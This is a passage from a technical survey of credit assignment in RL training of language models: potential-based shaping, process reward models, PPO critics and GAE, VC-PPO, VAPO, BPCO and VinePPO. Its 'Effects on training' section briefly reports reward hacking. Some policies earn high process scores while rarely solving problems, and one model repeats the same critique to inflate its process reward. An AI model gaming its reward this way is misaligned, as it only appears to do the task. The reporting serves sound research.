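In text generation without a discount, the proof takes one line. If every finished response has a potential of 0, the changes along a response add up to −Φ(prompt), which is the same for all responses to that prompt. Their ranking therefore cannot change. The two solutions above show this if the step scores serve as potentials and the prompt has a potential of 0.5:

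| | Correct, 3 steps | Wrong, 8 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Final reward | 1 | 0 |
| Sum of step scores | 2.7 | 6.4 |
| Total with step scores | 3.7 | 6.4 |
| Changes in potential | +0.4, 0, −0.9 | +0.3, six zeros, −0.8 |
| Total with changes in potential | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The correct solution is ahead by 1 again, although the potential still wrongly assigns 0.8 to the padding. A poor potential may slow learning, but it doesn't change the best policy. Ng and colleagues also prove a converse, that any other kind of added reward, apart from rescaling the original reward, can make a worse policy optimal in some problem.

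Klassen notes that, for every policy, the added reward lowers both Q(s, a) and V(s) by Φ(s), so their difference, the advantage, is unchanged. In the policy gradient, the return from prefix s becomes R − Φ(s), so the potential acts as a baseline. The ideal potential is the value of the best policy, which makes every optimal value zero and leaves the critic little to learn.

Progress scores are also differences, since Adv^μ(s, a) is the change in the prover's value across a step. If training added them to the reward and credited each step with all the reward from that step onward, the extra credit from prefix s would be α(R − V^μ(s)). This is a scaled copy of the final reward minus a baseline, so the choice of prover would not change the average direction of the update. Setlur and colleagues get a different update because they credit each step only with its own progress. This lets the prover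 influence what the policy learns, but it also removes the protection that a potential gives. Their analysis therefore requires that the prover's ranking of steps not conflict too much with the policy's own.

Redistributing the final score is another way to reward intermediate tokens without collecting labels. *Dense Reward for Free* divides the score among the tokens in proportion to the reward model's attention weights, which determine how much each token contributes to the representation at the last token. If the final score is 2.0 and three tokens have weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, they receive 0.2, 1.2 and 0.6.

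In tests on writing positive film reviews with the small model GPT-2, this method reached the best reward of ordinary training in fewer than half the steps. In a dialogue test, an automatic judge preferred its responses 69 percent of the time. But much of the benefit in that test may come from spreading the reward across tokens, however it is weighted. The average reward in training was 6.55 with attention weights, 6.44 with equal weights and 5.78 with the whole score given at the end. All tokens in a response receive a reward of the same sign, so a good sentence in a bad response is still penalized.

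*Dense Reward for Free* presents the method as potential-based, but the potential in its proof contains the final score, which a prefix does not determine when the policy samples its text. The method preserves the optimum because the weights add up to 1, which keeps each response's total reward proportional to its original score. However, the average update can differ from the one the original score would give. In the example, the third token influenced the whole score of 2.0, but a program that credits each token only with the rewards from that token onward gives it 0.6.

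### Accuracy of process reward models

Later work has been less favourable to completion-based labels. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained process reward models on labels from different sources and tested them in two ways. On ProcessBench, a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none, and the F1 score combines its accuracy on flawed solutions with its accuracy on correct ones. In the other test, the model had to choose the best of eight solutions.

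| Source of step labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Accuracy, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Completions, new data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A language model's judgments | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The model trained on human labels was the best at finding errors, with the least data. On the hardest problems, it located the first error in 30 percent of flawed solutions, against 12 percent for the model trained on the new completion data. The model trained on the new completion data was the best at choosing solutions, but the differences were small, and a plain majority vote scored 66.2 percent, more than any of these models. Zhang and colleagues explain that completion labels effectively turn a process reward model into a value model, because they measure future success instead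 of present correctness. That can make the model better at predicting the final answer and worse at finding mistakes.

The labels improved after filtering out solutions for which the completions and a language model's judgments disagreed on the location of the error. This left about 40 percent of the data. On ProcessBench, a model trained on that data matched one trained on the language model's judgments alone.

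Newer process reward models, including one of the designs in *ScalePRM* (2025), write out their reasoning before judging each step. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) trains such a model without step labels. The model writes an analysis, labels each step and predicts whether the final answer is correct, but it is rewarded only for that prediction. Checking the steps carefully makes the prediction more accurate, so training improves the step labels too. A 4-billion-parameter model achieved strong results on ProcessBench after training on only 3,200 solutions. Other methods derive step scores from a model's own token probabilities.

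### Effects on training

Several recent experiments support using step scores as a training signal. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) trained small models on GSM8K and reached 63.7 percent accuracy with step rewards alone, compared with 53.8 percent with outcome rewards alone and 33.1 percent before training. When the two rewards were combined, accuracy was 61.1 percent with step rewards at 90 percent of the weight and 49.3 percent with them at 10 percent, which is worse than outcome rewards alone.

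In *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), data-analysis agents did better with step rewards than with outcome rewards alone, reaching 78.7 percent on DABench. This is probably because the policy kept exploring. With step rewards, its entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, stayed near 0.18 and the reward kept improving. With outcome rewards, entropy fell to about 0.12 after 200 training steps and the reward stopped rising.

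Even a small amount of step feedback can help. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) found that training on final answers alone made models worse at abductive reasoning, or inferring an explanation from observations. Adding a step reward with a weight of 0.2 reversed the decline. This reward measured how well the model's reasoning matched a reference trace, so the result is better evidence for step-level information than for learned scorers.

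The evidence against using learned scorers alone is also strong. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) found that policies trained only on process scores could earn rewards above 0.9 while solving fewer than 4 percent of problems.

The problem can also appear when an outcome reward is present. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to write critiques of responses, with a process reward for resembling human critiques. Late in a long run, the model began repeating the same critique, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. The researchers then had the scorer check for repetition first. This blocks repetition but not other exploits the policy might learn.

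Many of the gains came from combining step scores with a separate check on the final answer, though the best result in *Reward Granularity in RLVR* did not. *VeriGate* (2026) says that process reward models can improve credit assignment but warns against making them the main reward, because a policy can learn to exploit their systematic errors. Its method uses the verifier to gate step-level supervision.

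A learned reward can also be designed to preserve the original optimum. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) trains a network to distinguish successful from unsuccessful attempts and uses it to derive step rewards. The paper proves that an optimal policy for these rewards is also optimal for the original task. Training converged about twice as fast, but the experiments were on robot control, so the speedup may differ for text.

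Shan and colleagues prefer value estimates to process rewards for a similar reason. An inaccurate baseline leaves the average update unchanged, so the policy gains nothing by exploiting the baseline's errors. This protection weakens when the update also uses the critic's later predictions.

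## Training a critic beside the policy

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses a critic both as a baseline and to predict the value of later states. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) tested the method on simulated robots and Atari games, and developers later adopted it for training language models on human feedback. PPO often failed when these models began to write long chains of reasoning, and much recent work on critics aims to fix these failures.

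### One iteration of PPO

At the start of each iteration, the program freezes a copy of the current policy, called π_old, and uses it to generate responses to a batch of prompts. A checker or reward model scores each finished response, and the score becomes the reward for its last token. Some programs also add a penalty for moving away from the reference model, but Lambert notes that many used to train reasoning models leave it out.

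After the policy generates a response, the critic predicts a value at every prefix. *T1* (2026), which trains agents to work in a computer terminal, uses a second full-size copy of the language model as the critic, with a scalar head (an output layer that produces a single number). If the head is linear, the prediction for prefix sₜ is V(sₜ) = w · hₜ, where hₜ is the network's internal representation of the prefix and w is a set of learned weights.

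From these predictions the program computes a one-step error for each token:

δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

The value after the last token is zero, so the last error is the final reward minus the last prediction. If the critic were exact, δₜ would equal the advantage of the token, because adding a token to a prefix has a known result. Real critics make errors, so generalized advantage estimation (GAE) also includes the errors at later tokens, with weights that shrink by a factor λ at each step:

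Âₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

At λ = 0, only the one-step error remains. At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the return minus V(sₜ), so the critic serves only as a baseline. In their GAE paper, Schulman and colleagues derive the formula as a weighted average of estimates that use the rewards from k tokens and then the critic's prediction for the rest, each with weight (1 − λ)λᵏ⁻¹. They also point out that a λ below 1 biases the update only if the critic is wrong, whereas a discount below 1 biases it even if the critic is exact.

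The advantages then weight the policy update. PPO takes several gradient steps on the same batch, so the policy gradually moves away from the one that wrote the responses. The program tracks this with the ratio ρₜ = π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ) and maximizes the average over tokens of

min( ρₜÂₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Âₜ )

where clip limits the ratio to the given range and ε is often 0.2. Take a token that had a probability of 0.40 when the policy wrote it. If its advantage is positive, the objective rises until the probability reaches 0.48 and is flat beyond that, so further increases earn nothing. If its advantage is negative, the objective is flat below 0.32. The minimum keeps the gradient active when the probability has moved the wrong way, so later steps can still correct it. In tests on seven simulated robots, where 0 was the score of a random policy and 1 the best result, this objective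 scored 0.82 with ε = 0.2. Without clipping it scored −0.39.

In the same iteration, the program trains the critic by regression. The target and the loss are

V̂ₜ = Âₜ + V_old(sₜ)

loss = average of (V(sₜ) − V̂ₜ)²

where V_old is the prediction made before the update. Some programs also limit how far each prediction can move in one iteration. The program then discards the batch and samples new responses from the updated policy.

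The critic affects the policy only through the advantages. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), every existing actor-critic method for language models works this way, and nobody has explored training a language model directly to raise the critic's output, as some robotics methods do.

### GAE on a four-token response

Suppose a response has four tokens and earns a reward of 1. The critic predicts 0.55 at the prompt, then 0.75, 0.40 and 0.80 after the first three tokens. Each one-step error is the next prediction minus the current one, with the reward of 1 used in place of a prediction after the last token.

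The advantages are easiest to compute from the end, because Âₜ = δₜ + λÂₜ₊₁. For λ = 0.95:

Â₄ = 0.20

Â₃ = 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.59

Â₂ = −0.35 + 0.95 × 0.59 = 0.21

Â₁ = 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.21 = 0.40

| Token | Prediction before it | One-step error | Advantage, λ = 1 | Advantage, λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | +0.20 | +0.45 | +0.40 |
| 2 | 0.75 | −0.35 | +0.25 | +0.21 |
| 3 | 0.40 | +0.40 | +0.60 | +0.59 |
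| 4 | 0.80 | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 |

Token 2 lowered the predicted chance of success by 0.35, but both settings give it a positive advantage because the response succeeded. Over many responses, failures after the same token would lower its average advantage. A smaller λ would penalize token 2 right away, which helps only if the critic is right about it.

With λ = 1, the critic's target at all four prefixes is the reward of 1. With λ = 0.95, the targets are 0.95, 0.96, 0.99 and 1.00, because they are partly based on the critic's own predictions. The difference between the two settings is small over four tokens but large over several thousand.

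### Why PPO failed on long reasoning

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) used PPO to train the open model Qwen2.5-32B on competition mathematics, with rewards from a rule-based checker. Soon after training began, the responses became much shorter and accuracy fell. The researchers traced the failure to two common practices: starting the critic from a reward model and using λ = 0.95 throughout.

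A reward model is trained only on its output at the last token. Yuan and colleagues found that its outputs at earlier tokens were lower the earlier the token came in the response. A critic initialized from such a model therefore predicts values that rise over the response, which gives early tokens a positive advantage whether or not they helped.

This can shorten responses. Suppose the true chance of success is 0.5 at every prefix, but the predictions climb steadily from 0.1 at the prompt to 0.5 after 1,000 tokens. Each token then has a one-step error of +0.0004, and with λ = 0.95 an early token that continues the response gets an advantage of only about +0.008. If the response instead ends at a prefix with a predicted value of 0.1, the final token's advantage is the reward minus 0.1, which averages +0.4. Training would therefore favour stopping early, even though that doesn't improve the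 chance of success. With λ = 1, continuing would also have an average advantage of +0.4, so this preference would disappear.

The common setting of λ = 0.95 in generalized advantage estimation weakens the effect of the final reward on early tokens. The final temporal-difference error has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, in the advantage of a token 100 positions before the end. The critic's targets use the same factor, so in a long response the critic learns early values almost entirely from its own predictions. Yuan and colleagues argue that λ = 0.95 made sense in robotics and Atari, where rewards accumulate throughout an episode and the return is very noisy, but is less justified when the only reward is a single score at the end.

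Their method, value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), has a remedy for each problem. The first is value pretraining, which holds the policy fixed, samples responses from it and trains the critic on the observed returns before policy training begins. The loss fell quickly at first and then more slowly. The researchers interpret the fast phase as the critic learning the right range and the slow phase as it learning which tokens help. After 100 steps of policy training, accuracy was 20.6 percent with 50 steps of value pretraining, 30.1 percent with 100 and 25.1 percent with 150.

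The other remedy is decoupled GAE, which uses one λ for the critic's targets and another for the policy's advantages. Yuan and colleagues set the critic's λ to 1, so its targets are observed returns, and kept 0.95 as the default for the policy. They argue that regression tolerates noisy targets because it averages them, while noise in the policy update slows learning.

The VC-PPO paper reports that these changes raised accuracy on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard high-school competition, from 5.6 to 49.0 percent. Part of that rise came from a longer context, since the first figure is from runs limited to 8,000 tokens and the second is from runs with 16,000. At 8,000 tokens, VC-PPO reached 41.9 percent, while GRPO, which replaces the critic with an average over several responses to the same prompt, reached 35.8 percent.

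The policy's λ made a clear difference when the critic's λ was 1:

| Policy λ | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 34.3% |
| 0.95 | 41.3% |
| 0.99 | 41.9% |
| 1.00 | 29.4% |

A run without decoupled GAE also scored 29.4 percent. Its science test score also matches the last row, so the run probably used λ = 1 for both networks. If so, it measures the benefit of bootstrapping in the policy update but does not show how much the critic gains from λ = 1.

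### Adjusting λ to the length of the response

A fixed λ treats short and long responses differently. The weights in GAE add up to about 1/(1 − λ), so with λ = 0.95 an advantage depends mainly on the next 20 tokens. That covers most of a 30-token answer but very little of a 10,000-token solution. The same researchers, now part of a larger ByteDance team, addressed this in *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) by making the span a fixed fraction α of the response length l:

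1/(1 − λ) = αl, and so λ = 1 − 1/(αl)

They used α = 0.05, so a response of 1,000 tokens gets λ = 0.98 and a span of 50 tokens, and one of 10,000 tokens gets λ = 0.998 and a span of 500. The critic uses λ = 1 at every length.

For long responses, the final error has a weight of about e^(−1/α) in the first token's advantage, regardless of length. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) gives this weight as 0.000045 for α = 0.1, 0.14 for α = 0.5 and 0.51 for α = 1.5. VAPO uses α = 0.05, which makes the weight about two billionths, so the advantages of its early tokens still depend almost entirely on the critic. More recent recipes often rely on the critic much less. *S3AC* (2026), for example, uses α = 1.5.

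VAPO scored 60.4 on AIME 2024 with Qwen2.5-32B, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem, and three repeated runs all peaked between 60 and 61. Ordinary PPO scored 5 and DAPO, a leading method without a critic, scored 50. Yue and colleagues then removed each of VAPO's seven changes to PPO in turn:

| Part removed | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Value pretraining | 11 |
| Separate λ for the critic | 33 |
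| Length-adaptive λ | 45 |
| Higher upper limit for clipping | 46 |
| Equal weight for every token in the batch | 53 |
| Extra training to imitate correct responses | 54 |
| Sixteen responses per prompt | 55 |

Removing any of VAPO's three changes to value learning lowered its score by at least 15 points, more than removing any of its other changes. But the critic does not account for all of VAPO's 10-point lead over DAPO. VAPO also trains the policy to imitate its own correct responses, and without that training the lead was 4 points.

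### Measuring a critic's accuracy

Developers usually judge a critic by its explained variance:

EV = 1 − Var(target − V(s)) / Var(target)

A critic's explained variance is 1 if it accounts for all the variation in its targets, 0 if its prediction is constant, and below 0 if its errors vary more than the targets. In *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), which trains language models to use tools, a critic with 7 billion parameters scored 0.52 on new responses after its warm-up and 0.79 at the end of training.

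When the policy uses λ = 1 and the targets are observed returns, the advantage is the return minus the critic's prediction. A negative score then means that subtracting the prediction adds noise. *EVPO* (2026) found that the sign of the critic's score reliably predicts whether the critic helps or hurts training.

Developers also use explained variance to choose the critic's learning rate. In preliminary runs for *T1* with a 27-billion-parameter model, increasing the critic's learning rate from 10 to 20 times the policy's raised explained variance from −39 to +0.11. At −39, the variance of the critic's errors is 40 times that of the returns. Developers have not agreed on a standard setting. VC-PPO's critic learns at twice the policy's rate, while *S3AC* uses five times the policy's rate and trains the critic twice on each batch.

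Explained variance is misleading when the target contains the critic's own predictions. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026), explained variance quickly approached 1 for a critic trained on targets with λ = 0.99, but the policy's training remained unstable.

A useless critic can still have an explained variance of nearly 1 when it is measured against its training targets. Suppose that half of all responses succeed, and that the critic predicts 0.9 throughout a random half of responses and 0.1 throughout the rest. In a long response with λ = 0.95, the target for an early prefix is almost entirely an average of the critic's predictions for the next few dozen prefixes. The target is therefore about 0.9 where the critic predicts 0.9 and about 0.1 where it predicts 0.1, so the explained variance is nearly 1. Against the actual rewards, the errors have a variance of 0.41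 and the rewards have a variance of 0.25, so the explained variance is −0.64.

Using observed rewards removes this problem, but even an exact critic cannot predict the randomness that remains in the reward, which limits its score. In the A/B example from the first section, exact values after the first token have a variance of 0.06 and the rewards have a variance of 0.2475, so the best possible score at that point is 0.24. The score also ignores constant error, so a critic that is always 0.3 too high scores the same as one without that error. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds that each policy produces its own responses, with their own variance, so a higher score under one training method does not prove that its critic is more accurate.

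### Best Practice Critic Optimization

Qi and colleagues published Best Practice Critic Optimization (BPCO) in August 2026. They built it by changing a standard PPO program one part at a time and watching for instability. They deliberately chose an easy test, training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, so a sound method should reach a reward of almost 1. They also tracked accuracy on AIME 2025 to check for overfitting.

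PPO failed this test even with λ = 1. Its reward rose and then collapsed, and the researchers stabilized it by changing the clipping rule. PPO limits the ratio of new to old probability, which affects rare and common tokens very differently. With ε = 0.2, a token with probability 0.001 can rise only to 0.0012 before clipping, while one with probability 0.9 can fall to 0.72. Divergence PPO (DPPO), from Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, limits the change in probability instead. In the version that BPCO uses, with π_old again the policy that wrote the response, the condition is

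|π(aₜ | sₜ) − π_old(aₜ | sₜ)| ≤ ε

Lowering λ to 0.99 made training unstable again. The researchers kept this setting as a stress test because it lets the critic's errors affect the policy update.

One source of error was the scalar head, which can output any number. The critic was predicting values outside the range from 0 to 1, although an average of rewards between 0 and 1 can't leave that range. BPCO converts the head's output z into a bounded prediction:

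V = R_min + (R_max − R_min) × (1/2 + arctan(z)/π)

Here π is the number 3.14…, and R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest possible rewards. For rewards between 0 and 1, outputs of 0, 1 and 10 become predictions of 0.50, 0.75 and 0.97. With this bound, training became stable and the reward approached 1.

Next, the researchers adopted VC-PPO's separate λ values, training the critic on final rewards while keeping λ = 0.99 for the policy. Training became faster and steadier, and explained variance fell to a believable level because it now measured how well the critic predicted real outcomes.

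They then stopped normalizing the advantages. Many PPO programs subtract the batch's mean advantage and divide by the standard deviation. As the policy masters its training problems, the true advantages shrink, and the updates should shrink with them. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps the updates large, since it turns advantages of +0.001 and −0.001 into +1 and −1. Subtracting the mean can reverse an advantage's sign. If the batch average is +0.03, a token with an advantage of +0.01 ends up at −0.02 and becomes less likely. Without normalization, the training reward was about the same and accuracy on AIME 2025 was higher.

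The critic is only needed during training, so it can take inputs that the policy never receives. Giving it the reference answer made the reward rise faster and increased explained variance. But on this small dataset, AIME accuracy also peaked sooner and then declined, which suggests overfitting.

The last change was VAPO's length-adaptive λ, with α = 0.4 and without the reference answer. At the first token, the final error then has a weight of about 0.08. The model learned the training problems fastest with a fixed λ of 0.99, but its AIME accuracy fell after an early peak. With λ = 1, accuracy did not fall this way, but training was slower. The adaptive setting best balanced training speed and AIME accuracy.

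#### Tests on larger tasks

Qi and colleagues then compared BPCO with two other methods on about 40,300 problems, with responses of up to 24,000 tokens. One was Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which sampled 16 responses per prompt. The other was a strong critic-based method that already used Monte Carlo targets and length-adaptive λ but kept the unbounded head and normalized advantages. All three used DPPO and the same total number of responses. BPCO did better than both in training and on AIME 2025.

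In a version of BPCO where the critic saw the answer, removing the bound slowed training and reduced accuracy, while restoring normalization made only a modest difference. On this larger dataset, showing the critic the answer improved AIME accuracy as well as training speed.

Since BPCO samples one response per prompt, it trains on 16 times as many different prompts in each iteration as the group method, and some of its advantage may come from that variety. With 8,192 responses per batch, however, VAPO scored 5 points higher when it sampled 16 responses for each of 512 prompts than when it sampled one for each of 8,192 prompts.

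The results with larger models were more mixed. In training runs on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, BPCO beat the group method on the post-trained version and was about equal to it on the base version. On the post-trained version, the older critic method made no progress on AIME after the first 100 steps.

In another experiment, a language model graded answers to open-ended prompts against a rubric written for each prompt. BPCO learned faster than both alternatives, but the group method eventually caught up. Showing the critic the rubric increased its explained variance without improving the policy, so a more accurate critic does not always lead to a better policy.

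Qi and colleagues list several limits. Their evidence covers only mathematics and rubric rewards, and the bound requires a known range of rewards. The critic can be shown an answer or rubric only if one exists. Matching the number of responses does not account for the memory and computation needed to train the critic.

### When a critic is worth its cost

Wei and colleagues measured that computation while comparing PPO and GRPO over more than 1,200 training runs. They varied how much PPO relied on the critic and the batch size, which is the number of responses used for each policy update. They expected batch size to matter because a larger batch reduces noise but not bias.

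Their analysis looks at how closely an update points in the direction of the true policy gradient, measured by the cosine of the angle between them. For a batch of B responses, the average cosine is approximately

c / √(1 + ν/B)

where c is the cosine that an unlimited batch would reach and ν measures the noise. A biased method has a lower c. Suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, and GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 1,000. With 100 responses, PPO's cosine is 0.57 and GRPO's is 0.30. With 10,000 responses, they are 0.80 and 0.95. The two methods are equal at 1,500 responses.

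The training runs followed this pattern. When a 3-billion-parameter model was trained on mathematics problems, the best version of PPO beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of 4 and 16. With batches of 1,024 or more, GRPO overtook the PPO version that relied heavily on the critic (α = 0.1) and matched those that relied on it less (α = 0.5 and 1.5). Agents trained on long tasks in a computer terminal also did better with PPO at small batch sizes, and GRPO caught up only at 2,048 responses. This is consistent with longer tasks having noisier updates.

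For the terminal agents, PPO with 128 responses per update matched GRPO with 512 while using about 91 hours of GPU time instead of 342. With 2,048 responses, GRPO matched PPO using 18 to 29 percent less computation. Training a critic therefore saved computation when responses were scarce but added to it when they were plentiful. The terminal result comes from a single training run per setting, and these critics saw hidden information such as the grading tests, so an ordinary critic might do worse.

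The results also conflict on how much the choice of λ matters. In simulated robot tasks, PPO with λ = 1 scored almost the same as PPO with α = 1.5, so light bootstrapping added little beyond the benefit of a baseline. But λ = 1 was clearly worse in VC-PPO and slower in BPCO. Batch size and the number of updates each project ran may explain part of the difference.

### Predictions that stay flat within a response

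A critic can have good explained variance just by telling easy prompts from hard ones. For credit assignment, its predictions must also fall when a response goes wrong. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, tested this by restarting the policy from 19 points in each of 64 mathematics responses and sampling 128 to 256 continuations per point to estimate the values directly. The estimated chance of success often changed sharply from one point to the next, while the critic's predictions hardly changed and sometimes moved in the wrong direction.

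This critic had the Monte Carlo targets that VC-PPO and BPCO recommend, so every prefix of a response shared one target. Li and colleagues show that the squared error then splits into two parts:

average of (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + average of (vₜ − v̄)²

Here vₜ is the prediction at prefix t, v̄ is the average prediction in the response and R is the response's reward. The last term penalizes variation within the response. If a successful response (R = 1) has predictions of 0.2 and 0.8, its loss is 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34, while two predictions of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.25. Over unlimited responses, the loss is still lowest at the true values, however much they vary. The term can therefore matter only while the critic is learning from limited data, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

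Li and colleagues also found that neighbouring prefixes move the critic's parameters in nearly the same direction, because they share almost all their text. AlphaGo's developers had a similar problem with neighbouring positions when training its value network, and solved it by taking one position from each game. Li and colleagues train the critic at only three points in each response, 30, 60 and 90 percent of the way through, and add a fourth at 95 percent for long responses.

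| Average on seven mathematics tests | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, critic trained at every token | 37.6% | 48.5% |
| GRPO | 39.3% | 47.9% |
| PPO, critic trained at three or four points | 45.6% | 50.5% |

The critic's errors fell by 36, 11 and 21 percent at the three main points, but the critic was trained at those points, so the improvement elsewhere may be smaller. Choosing three points at random gave the 4-billion-parameter model only 36.6 percent accuracy, slightly less than training at every token. Random points reduce the number of penalized predictions just as much, so the spacing of the points, or always having one near the end, probably matters more than that reduction. Adding the point at 95 percent raised accuracy from 44.1 to 45.6 percent and greatly reduced repetition in the responses.

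## Estimating values by sampling continuations

Instead of training a critic, a program can restart from a prefix, let the policy finish the text K times and average the rewards:

V̂(s) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_K) / K

Here R₁ to R_K are the rewards of the separate continuations from prefix s. The average is unbiased even when K is 1. However, it is noisy, and generating the continuations takes extra compute.

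### How noisy the estimate is

With a reward of 0 or 1, each continuation succeeds with probability p = V(s), so the variance of an estimate from K continuations is p(1 − p)/K. This variance is largest at p = 0.5 and zero when the outcome is certain. A step's advantage is the difference between two values, so its estimate contains the errors of both value estimates. The table gives the standard errors when both values are near 0.5.

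| Continuations per prefix | Standard error of a value | Standard error of an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.707 |
| 3 | 0.289 | 0.408 |
| 9 | 0.167 | 0.236 |
| 256 | 0.031 | 0.044 |

Kazemnejad and colleagues show several solutions with the estimated advantage of each step. Most steps that change the chance of success change it by 0.2 to 0.6. In one solution, two steps that complete a square raise the chance of success by 0.2 and then 0.5. In another, the model has to find g(4) from a formula for g(f(x)). It computes f(4) instead of solving f(x) = 4, and the chance of success falls by 0.6.

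Estimates from nine continuations will usually show a change in value of 0.6 but can miss one of 0.2. In the A/B example from the first section, token A has an advantage of +0.20. With nine continuations before it and nine after it, the estimated advantage has the wrong sign 12 percent of the time and is exactly zero 13 percent of the time. A third solution from Kazemnejad and colleagues may show this kind of noise. Two routine steps in adding fractions have advantages of −0.3 and +0.4, although neither contains a real error or insight. The estimated value between the steps is added in the first advantage and subtracted in the second, so a single estimate that was too low by chance would produce this pattern.

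The noise is much smaller when the outcome is nearly certain. If p = 0.99, there is a 91 percent chance that all nine continuations succeed, so a step that changes nothing usually gets an estimated advantage of exactly zero.

*ForkGRPO* (2026) measured the effect of the number of continuations, K, for diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over several passes. On grade-school mathematics, the estimated change between neighbouring states had the right sign 74 percent of the time with two continuations, 84 percent with four, 92 percent with eight and 95 percent with 16. The reference values were averages over 32 continuations that included the ones being tested, so the true agreement is probably lower.

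Sampling only a few continuations can also produce more variance than sampling none. Weighting a step by the response's final reward minus an exact baseline gives a variance of about 0.25 near p = 0.5. Weighting it by the difference between two values, each estimated from K continuations, gives a variance of about 0.5/K, which is 0.5 for K = 1, 0.25 for K = 2 and 0.056 for K = 9.

### VinePPO

VinePPO puts these estimates into PPO in place of the critic's predictions. One iteration works as follows:

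1. The policy writes eight responses to each of 64 problems, and a checker scores the answers.
2. The program splits each response into steps. For MATH, it splits at line breaks and punctuation but not inside formulas, and then tries to divide steps longer than 100 characters. For GSM8K, it splits only at line breaks.
3. At the start of each step, the policy writes nine new continuations, and their average reward becomes the value of that prefix.
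4. Every token in a step receives the same advantage, which is the value after the step minus the value before it. For the last step, the observed reward takes the place of the value after it.
5. The program performs the usual clipped PPO update on the original 512 responses.

The policy doesn't train on the extra continuations, because the program has no step values for them.

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested VinePPO on RhoMath, with 1.1 billion parameters, and DeepSeekMath, with 7 billion, after fine-tuning both models on worked solutions. They kept the settings they had tuned for PPO, including λ = 1, and changed only the advantage estimates. VinePPO had the highest test accuracy with both models on both datasets, ahead of PPO, GRPO and several other methods.

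On MATH, VinePPO's iterations were slower but it needed far fewer of them to reach PPO's best accuracy:

| | RhoMath 1.1B | DeepSeekMath 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Time per iteration, PPO | 80 seconds | 312 seconds |
| Time per iteration, VinePPO | 380 seconds | 583 seconds |
| Reduction in iterations to PPO's peak | 9 times | 2.8 times |
| Reduction in total time to PPO's peak | 3.0 times | 1.51 times |

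The larger model needed 2.8 times fewer iterations, each 1.87 times as long, so training should be 1.5 times faster, which agrees with the total time. For the smaller model, the same calculation gives a speedup of only 1.9, so the reported 3.0 is less certain.

With RhoMath, accuracy rose as the number of continuations, K, went from 1 to 3 to 9, and the improvement per iteration more than made up for the extra generation time. Removing the critic saves memory, since a critic with 7 billion parameters needs 112 GB for its weights and optimizer.

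These experiments show that sampling was better than an ordinary critic on short solutions. They limited responses to 1,024 tokens, and the critic had none of the later improvements, such as value pretraining or training on a few well-separated prefixes.

### Testing the critic against 256 continuations

To find out why PPO did worse, Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled 256 continuations at each reasoning step and used the averages as reference values. They then tested DeepSeekMath's critic on MATH in three ways.

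A prediction counted as correct if it was within 0.05 of the reference. The critic's accuracy started low and rose to 65 percent during training, while VinePPO's estimates were correct 70 to 90 percent of the time. VinePPO's high score depends on prefixes whose true value is near 0 or 1. With nine continuations, an estimate cannot be within 0.05 of a true value of 0.5, because the nearest possible results, 4/9 and 5/9, are both 0.056 away.

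Another test measured how often the critic gave the highest value to the best of five next steps that the policy generated from the same prefix. For most of training, the critic did little better than chance, which is 20 percent. VinePPO's estimates identified the best step much more often.

The critic's error also grew later in the solution, whereas VinePPO's shrank. The researchers suggest that the critic can rely on memorization in early steps, which resemble the training data, but less so in later steps, which are more varied. Sampling becomes more accurate because p moves towards 0 or 1 as the answer is settled, which reduces p(1 − p).

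This critic still had an explained variance of 0.7 to 0.9, which a critic can reach just by telling easy problems from hard ones. Suppose that half of all responses have an average value of 0.8 and half have an average of 0.2. Within each response, the value is 0.15 above that average at half of the prefixes and 0.15 below it at the others. A critic that always predicts the response's average then has an explained variance of

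1 − 0.0225 / (0.09 + 0.0225) = 0.80

Each of the critic's predictions is off by 0.15, so none counts as correct. If the critic also gives all five possible next steps the same value, using those values to choose the best step is no better than guessing.

Li and colleagues split a critic's squared error into the error in its average prediction for each response and the error in how its predictions change within the response. During their PPO runs, the critic became better at telling successful responses from failed ones, while its predictions varied less within each response.

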